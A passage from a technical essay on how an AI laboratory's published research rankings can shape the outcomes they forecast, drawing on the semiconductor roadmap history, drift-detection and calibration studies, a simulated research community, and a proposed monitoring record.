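The ITRS's failed forecasts are more informative about causes than its successful ones, because the same firms read both. The 2003 edition predicted that processor speeds would rise from 2.98 gigahertz that year to 53.2 in 2018, an increase of about 21% a year. By mid-2004, Intel had canceled planned upgrades to its single-core desktop processors and was moving to chips with several cores. Designers could no longer raise speeds at the old rate because the chips would have used too much power.

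Khan compared the roadmaps' projections with actual processors. Gate length, a key dimension of a transistor, shrank faster than every edition had projected, while processor speed and chip size leveled off much earlier than projected. Shared belief was not enough to make all three follow the roadmap. They diverged because engineers still had ways to shrink the gate but not to remove the extra heat.

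The coordination example can include such limits if we let *s* be the chance that the technology works when everyone is ready. Preparing is then worth 5*ps* − 2. If *s* is 35%, a firm expects to lose 0.25 by preparing even when it is certain that the others will prepare, so no roadmap could make preparing worthwhile.

Rising costs have a similar effect before chipmakers reach any hard limit. If preparing costs 1 more, the firm gains only 2 when the others are ready and loses 3 when they aren't. It now prepares only if it thinks the others are more than 60% likely to be ready, so the roadmap is no longer enough to make it prepare. If the cost rises by another 1, that threshold rises to 80%. Chipmakers faced this problem in the 2000s, when each new generation of chips cost more to design and make and brought a smaller gain in performance.

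### Research the roadmap left out

A shared schedule can also draw researchers away from directions that aren't on it. The 1992 roadmap covered only CMOS, the mainstream type of silicon chip. The 1994 edition warned about physical limits and encouraged work on new kinds of device, but did so in a section titled "Needs Not Addressed". The 1997 edition barely mentioned the subject.

According to Khan, academic researchers began to cite the roadmap's problems in grant applications, which pulled their work toward the industry's short-term needs. An analysis for two industry groups in 1995 had already found that long-term research received too little money. When Khan finished the study in 2017, the industry still had no successor to the CMOS transistor.

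The roadmap made it harder to notice that research on a successor was being neglected. As long as each generation of chips arrived on time, nothing in the industry's records showed that it needed this research. But the roadmap is not clearly to blame for the lack of a successor. Several companies had cut back their central research laboratories for other reasons, and a good successor may be very hard to find however many people look for it.

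### What a laboratory should do with its rankings

A laboratory can keep its research judge's rankings private, publish the order alone, or publish it with the uncertainty and the main alternatives.

| | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rankings private | Outsiders don't crowd into the top direction because of them | Outsiders can't prepare tools for it or point out mistakes |
| Publish the order alone | Everyone has one direction to prepare for | A tiny difference in score can move many teams, and lower-ranked directions lose support |
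| Publish with uncertainty and alternatives | Readers can recognize close calls and keep other directions going | Effort may be too scattered to build anything that needs many groups at once |

The decision to publish depends mainly on whether outside work would help the laboratory's own work or duplicate it. If direction A needs a dataset, a simulator and new instruments from three different groups, each group faces the chipmakers' problem. Keeping the ranking private could leave all three at 30%, each waiting for the others. If A is a race to prove one theorem, extra teams mostly repeat one another's work, so there is less reason to announce that A looks promising.

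#### Close calls

Publishing only the ranking works badly when the scores are close. Suppose the judge gives A a 62% chance of success and B 60%, a difference well within its margin of error. If 100 outside teams see only that A ranks first, 90 might choose it. If they also see the scores and the margin of error, they might split evenly. Suppose also that a direction's output grows with the square root of the number of teams, so that four times as many teams produce twice as much. The 90–10 split yields √90 + √10, or about 12.6, and the even split yields 2√50, or about 14.1. In this example, publishing the scores and margin of error raises the field's output by about 12%.

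#### Too many alternatives

With shared tools, the same openness can do harm. Suppose the laboratory lists three equally good plans and each supplier has to pick one. If everyone chooses at random, the chance that the others are preparing for the same plan is at most one in three, which is below the 40% a firm needs to go ahead. So they all wait, although any one of the plans would have worked.

A range of probabilities causes less trouble. If the laboratory publishes a 60% chance that the others will be ready, with a range from 35% to 85%, a firm that acts on the average still prepares. Only a firm cautious enough to plan for the bottom of the range would wait.

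The laboratory can get most of both benefits by naming one main plan, listing the alternatives, and stating what result, by what date, would justify switching. This is close to Garcia's description of a roadmap. The laboratory should also expect its list to be incomplete. In the SEMATECH workshops of 1987 and 1988, planners considered several ways to print 0.35-micron features, including X-rays, but had no plan to extend the existing optical method that far. The industry chose the optical method in 1994.

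#### Forecasts and targets

The laboratory should also say whether a number it publishes is a forecast or a goal. The 1994 roadmap mixed the two, so readers couldn't tell how likely its authors thought the schedule was. Suppose the judge gives A a 40% chance of success if no outside group prepares and 70% if three do. Publishing only the 70% would mislead a group deciding whether to be the first to prepare. The laboratory should publish both numbers with their conditions, and say how many groups have committed so far.

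To publish a single self-consistent number instead, the laboratory would have to estimate how outsiders will react to that number. A mistake in this estimate would matter more if the laboratory has a lot of performative power.

#### Sharing with a few partners

Some laboratories may prefer to show their rankings only to the groups whose help they need. SEMATECH began similarly, as a consortium of American firms that turned away the Japanese chipmaker NEC in 1988. A small group can coordinate without drawing in the whole field, but it shuts out people who might know better. In chipmaking, much of the best equipment came from abroad, and SEMATECH eventually admitted foreign members.

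Rivals who agree privately on what to research may also face antitrust claims. Flamm notes that American chipmakers could coordinate so closely only because a 1980s law gave registered research consortia limited protection from such claims. AI companies that wanted to share rankings with one another would need to check whether they had similar protection.

Secrecy has limits too, because outsiders can guess a laboratory's ranking from its hiring, grants and released tools. If they will guess anyway, publishing the scores with their uncertainty may do less harm than letting them infer a confident ranking that the laboratory's judge never produced.

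## Telling self-caused change from outside change after deployment

The accuracy of a laboratory's research judge can change after deployment whether or not the laboratory publishes its rankings, and the right response depends on the cause. A fall in accuracy doesn't show what caused it, and may be a sign of success. One of Fybish and Susnjak's examples is a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon return. Suppose it predicts that 30% of the patients it flags will return, and follow-up care cuts that to 15%. The forecast is then double the actual rate, but only because the hospital acted on it. If a mild winter had halved the returns instead, the error would be the same.

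Steady accuracy is also an unreliable guide. Suppose a new tool raises direction A's success rate by ten points while crowding lowers it by ten. The judge's forecasts stay accurate, so the laboratory notices neither change.

A model can change which cases arrive or how a given kind of case turns out. In Fybish and Susnjak's hospital example, a triage system alters who comes in, and follow-up care alters how patients fare. A research judge could have both effects, because researchers may submit more of the proposals it favors and its support may change how often those proposals succeed. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza (2026) found in simulated data that changes with different causes leave different patterns in the data and in a model's predictions. Those patterns can suggest a cause, but a laboratory has to vary its judge's predictions to find out whether the judge is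 responsible.

### Detecting changes in which cases arrive

In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues distinguish change caused by a model from outside change by replacing the model's predictions with arbitrary ones and checking whether later cases depend on them.

1. Divide the cases into groups by one feature, such as loan applicants' income. Predict 1 for everyone in one group and 0 for everyone in the next, like the squares of a checkerboard. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, swap the predictions.
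2. Compare the beginning and end of each trial. Measure how much more or less common the correctly predicted cases have become, and do the same for the wrongly predicted ones.
3. After many trials, test whether the two sets of changes differ.

If predictions have no influence, the two sets should look alike. An outside trend can also make one group more common. But because of the swaps, the trend favors the correct predictions in one trial and the wrong ones in the next, so its effect tends to cancel out.

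The researchers knew of no dataset with confirmed feedback, so they generated their own, with 100,000 cases per run and usually 1,000 per trial. In some runs, correct predictions made similar cases rarer, much as crowding can drive teams out of a research direction. When this feedback was strong, the method detected it in at least 94% of runs. The detection rate fell to 50% when feedback was a tenth as strong, and to only 4% when it was a hundredth as strong. The method raised a false alarm in 10% of runs with no feedback. Across all the experiments, false alarms reached 20%, which the researchers consider low, although a significance level of 1% should produce far fewer.

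They also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loans, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed completely for credit card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. A laboratory looking for rare breakthroughs would have the same difficulty.

The standard detector ADWIN, which monitors the incoming data, was better than the new method at detecting feedback from a simple model, but it can't distinguish feedback from outside change. DDM, another standard detector, monitors a model's error rate. It missed the feedback every time because the feedback didn't raise the error rate and sometimes lowered it. A laboratory that tracks only its judge's accuracy would likewise miss feedback that doesn't reduce that accuracy.

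The new method became less reliable once a model that caused its own feedback handled a quarter of the cases, because that model soon brought the data to a stable state. Its predictions still shaped the data after that, but the data no longer changed. A laboratory should therefore test for feedback before its judge brings the data to a stable state.

### Detecting changes in outcomes

In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) test whether predictions affect outcomes. They randomly give each case a high or low prediction, much as a funding lottery assigns grants, and compare the outcomes.

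They estimate the number of cases needed in each group as:

N = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²)/(2*d*²)

Here *s* is the sum of the two groups' success rates, *d* is the difference between them, and 3.84 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. If a high score raises a project's chance of success from 45% to 60%, N is about 85. At that size the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a laboratory would need about 174 projects in each group. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52%, it would need almost 10,000 in each group.

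The paper also applies the test to real data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random positions on the page. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's data (*p* = 0.014) but not in the women's (*p* = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was so small that the test detected it in only about half of samples of 100,000. Position is also a loose substitute for a prediction, since it doesn't forecast anything.

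In another follow-up, *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) built a classifier that learns how the data moved in one round and is designed to ignore similar movements later. In a simulation based on credit records, with drift in a constant direction, its accuracy fell from 76.0% in the first round to 71.9% in the fifth and 56.8% in the tenth. A model retrained every round stayed at about 71.4%.

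The classifier did worse when the researchers retrained the model that was causing the drift, because each retraining changed the drift's direction. They conclude that retraining less often may be better when outcomes arrive slowly, as they do in research.

### What a research version would need

These papers do not test either detection method on research decisions, and a laboratory that wanted to do so would first have to decide what to randomize. If it assigned scores at random and allocated computing time according to them, it would measure the combined effect of the score and the computing time. It could isolate the effect of the score by giving every project the same computing time and randomizing only the score that researchers see.

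The laboratory would also need enough short projects. At 100 experiments a day, a trial of 1,000 would take ten days, but a full run of 100,000 would take almost three years. Most of the feedback would have to appear within a trial. Agents might change their proposals within ten days, but outside researchers probably wouldn't.

Gower-Winter and Krempl leave delayed outcomes to future work. In the meantime, a laboratory can compare all projects at the same age, for example 90 days after they start, instead of comparing only the finished ones.

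The test also assumes that predictions affect all cases similarly. Suppose a high score raises success by ten points in directions that share tools and lowers it by ten in an equal number of crowded ones. The average effect is then zero, and the test detects no effect. Testing each direction separately would reveal both effects but require more projects.

### Calibrated forecasts with the largest possible error

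Checking the judge's calibration is easier than running a randomized test, because ordinary records are enough. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the projects to which it gives a 60% chance succeed. Multicalibration applies the same standard within many groups, such as cheap projects or those in direction A. Perdomo writes the requirement as:

|E[*c*(*x*, *p*)(*y* − *p*)]| ≤ ε

Here *x* is a project's features, *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The function *c* selects or weights the projects in a particular check, and ε is the largest error allowed.

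Forecasts can pass every such check that varies continuously with *p* and still have the highest performative risk available. In the example Perdomo uses to prove this, the success rate is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. If the judge announces 50% for a random half of its projects and 50.1% for the rest, the two groups succeed 51% and 49.1% of the time. The average success rate is then 50.05%, the same as the average forecast. Checking the two forecasts separately would take about 20,000 outcomes for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point error.

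| Forecast | Success rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 50% or 50.1%, at random | About 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

A calibration check compares the judge's forecasts only with the outcomes they produced, so it can't show that a forecast of either 0% or 100% would have a far lower error. Low error also doesn't show which of these two forecasts is better, because almost all projects fail under a forecast of 0% and almost all succeed under 100%.

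Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts are often about as easy to find in this setting as in ordinary prediction. A laboratory that trains its judge to pass calibration tests can therefore expect it to pass, so passing is little evidence that the judge is choosing well. A failure is still a good reason to investigate.

### Changing the world and learning from it

Good results from a pilot group can also mislead, because the group may not react to forecasts the way everyone else does. *Performative Learning Theory* studies a model that an organization trains on a sample and then uses on a population. It gives upper limits on how much worse the model can perform on the population than on the sample.

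Part of the limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part grows with *m*/*n*, where *n* is the sample size and *m* is the largest number of sample members who react to predictions in any round, so a larger sample doesn't remove this part if the same fraction keeps reacting. Retraining multiplies this part by the sum 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, with one more term for each round, where *k* combines the strength of the feedback with how strongly retraining responds to new data. The sum stays bounded if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

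This creates a trade-off between changing people's behavior and learning from it. An employment office that sends more people to job training may help more of them, but its records then show less about how new clients would do without training.

The paper illustrates the limit with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had some change in their data within two weeks. The paper treats these changes as reactions to predictions, but the records can't show that predictions caused them. The resulting limit on the extra loss is 0.30, with 0.01 from sampling error and 0.29 from reactions. For comparison, always forecasting 50% would give a total loss of 0.69 on the same scale.

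In the worst case, people in the test sample make the forecasts come true, but the wider population reacts in a way that makes them wrong. The paper's example is a navigation app that a company tests in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The test users follow the app's predictions, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite.

A research judge could have the same problem. Suppose it forecasts a 60% success rate for direction A, and the laboratory shows the forecast to 20 partner teams. They build shared tools, and 60% of their projects succeed. The laboratory then publishes the forecast, 200 more teams move into A, and the success rate falls to 35%. Retraining the judge on the partners' results would only have made it more confident in the 60% forecast.

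A pilot can also show how many people are likely to react. If 30 of 200 randomly chosen teams change topic in response to a forecast, the paper's formula gives 95% confidence that less than about 19% of the field would do so. If 150 changes occur over five rounds of 200 teams each, that limit falls to about 17%. But this calculation treats the rounds as independent, which isn't realistic if the same teams take part every time. Partner teams that volunteered would be an even worse guide to the field.

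The paper recommends deploying the initial model and using later rounds only to estimate reactions to its predictions, because the paper's guarantee weakens each time the model trains on data changed by its own predictions. That makes sense if reactions are the main source of change. But if AI also makes experiments much cheaper, the initial model will go out of date.

### A simulated research community

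In a simulation, the designers know every rule, so they can change one and follow the effects. *Science Utopia?* simulates research worlds in which one language model, Qwen3-32B, plays all the researchers, reviewers and funders. Its 61 worlds produced about 400,000 publication decisions and 1.2 million reviews.

Each simulated year, researchers choose directions and collaborators, submit papers and apply for grants. Reviewers score the papers, and conferences accept the highest-scoring ones. Others can then cite the accepted papers, and a researcher's publication record affects later funding. Researchers remember their reviews and grant decisions, can resubmit rejected papers, and leave when they run out of money.

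| Change in the rules | Result after ten years |
|---|---|
| Researchers may resubmit rejected papers | Reviews per active reviewer are 6.64 instead of 2.25 |
| New researchers join every year, without resubmission | Reviews per active reviewer are 2.07 instead of 2.25 |
| Each project may submit two papers instead of one, and grants grow with demand | 69% more accepted papers, but 29% of the original researchers remain instead of 49% |
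| Each project may submit two papers instead of one, and the number of grants is fixed | 63% more accepted papers, but 24% of the original researchers remain instead of 39% |

In the last two rows, a monitor that counted only papers would report a success while many researchers were leaving.

The simulation also shows how selection could mislead a research judge. Papers furthest from their authors' recent work were accepted 21.8% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the closest ones. Among accepted papers, the furthest averaged 1.98 citations within three years and the closest averaged 0.95. A judge trained only on accepted papers might conclude that changing topic doubles a paper's influence. The advantage disappears if we count rejected papers as having no citations, since the averages are then 0.43 for the furthest papers and 0.46 for the closest.

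In the simulation, researchers who narrowly won an early grant had no detectable advantage in later funding. This seems to conflict with evidence from real funders, because Bol and colleagues found a large advantage in the Netherlands. But Traag and colleagues attribute that advantage mainly to unsuccessful applicants not reapplying. The simulation lacks this mechanism, since every simulated applicant near the cutoff applied again.

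Other simplifications limit what the simulation can show about a research judge. The simulation has 53 fixed research directions, so no new field can appear. The agents also submit real computer science papers from 2016 to 2025 instead of doing new research. Funding can therefore affect who submits a paper, but it can't make a discovery possible. Funding work that leads to a discovery is the main way a judge's forecast could fulfill itself. Some comparisons used only one simulated world for each set of rules.

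A simulation like this can show that certain rules are enough to produce a pattern, but not how strong the same effect is in a real field. Researchers could still use it to test monitoring methods by adding a judge to some simulated worlds and an outside shock to others, then checking whether a monitor identified the right cause.

### Benchmarks and AI advice

Published papers seem to offer a more independent check on AI's research choices. *HindSight* (2026) scores an AI system's ideas by whether they match high-impact papers published after a cutoff date. Ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match (correlation −0.29). Tang and Yang found that AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords at the research frontier a year later, while human follow-up papers covered 36.5%.

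Such tests can fail if the AI system has already seen the answers. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes an idea-generation system whose developers rejected a public benchmark partly because their model may have been trained on the papers in it. Those papers date from after October 2023, but the model came out in December 2025. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can also find answers on the web during a test, and recommends building tests from papers published after a model's training cutoff.

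Newer papers don't solve the problem if their authors took advice from AI. Suppose an AI system's proposals match 10% of later papers when researchers work independently. If 30% of papers then come from researchers who consult a similar system, and half of those papers match the first system's proposals, the overall match rate rises to 22% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%), although the first system's judgment hasn't improved. If researchers instead avoid ideas that AI suggests to everyone, the match rate could fall.

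Comparing the system's output with human papers doesn't remove this effect, because authors who consult the same system may also become more alike. Older papers were written without AI advice but are more likely to be in the training data.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 2026 papers in their benchmark had help from AI. They argue that the papers still reflect human taste because people judged the problems worth pursuing and decided to publish. This is a fair defense if the aim is to describe what people choose, but it doesn't make those choices independent of AI, since people can choose from a list that AI wrote.

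A laboratory can estimate its own influence by withholding some proposals at random. Suppose it shares 500 proposals with outside researchers and keeps another 500 private. If later papers match 20% of the shared proposals and 12% of the private ones, sharing raised the match rate by about 8 percentage points. The 12% may still include AI influence, because researchers could get similar ideas from other AI systems.

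### A monitoring record

The laboratory can combine these checks in one record. Suppose, as in the earlier example, it funds the 20 directions its judge ranks highest out of 100 and draws ten of the others by lottery. For every decision, it should record the following.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full ranking, forecasts and judge version, saved before the decision | Nobody can adjust a forecast after seeing the result |
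| Each direction's probability of selection: 100% for the top 20 and 12.5% for the rest | The laboratory can weight the outcomes correctly |
| Outcomes of the chosen directions at a fixed age, including abandoned projects | Early failures and slow projects stay in the data |
| The same outcomes for the randomly chosen directions | They show how the judge's choices compare with a lottery |
| Outside papers, grants and product releases in each direction, and the date outsiders learned the ranking | The laboratory can see whether other teams moved before or after its announcement |
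| The cost of experiments, the AI agents in use, and who proposed each project | These details help identify changes in research methods and AI influence |

All 30 directions should receive the same support. Differences between the chosen and random groups can then suggest a cause.

| Chosen directions | Random directions | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success falls | Success falls by a similar amount | A general change in the field or in research methods | Retrain on recent outcomes |
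| Success falls | No change | Crowding, or an outside event that affects only the chosen directions | Stop moving resources toward them and check when other teams arrived |
| No change | Success rises | The judge is missing new opportunities | Test more low-ranked directions, then retrain |

Suppose the success rate falls from 60% to 45% in the chosen directions and from 30% to 28% in the random ones. The rate has fallen 13 points more in the chosen directions. With 100 independent projects in each group each quarter, the standard error of that difference is about 9.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 400, the standard error is under 5 points and the difference is much more convincing. Projects in the same direction often succeed or fail together, so the laboratory will probably need more projects than it would if they were independent.

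Even a clear difference doesn't prove that the judge caused it. A rival may have entered the same directions for its own reasons. If other teams arrived only after the laboratory published its ranking, self-caused crowding is more plausible. To test this, the laboratory could withhold a random half of the top directions from its next published ranking and compare how many teams enter each half.

The laboratory should also decide in advance when to stop following the judge. In this example, the chosen directions start with a 30-point lead over the random ones, and a reasonable rule is to pause if the lead is below 15 points for two quarters in a row. With 100 independent projects in each group, an unchanged lead would trigger a pause in any given pair of quarters less than once in 1,000 times. If the lead fell to zero, the rule would trigger a pause within two quarters about 98% of the time.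 If it fell to 15 points, the chance would be only 25%, so smaller declines would take longer to notice.

During a pause, the laboratory can finish current projects and choose new directions by lottery. It should retrain the judge only after it has enough outcomes from those directions.
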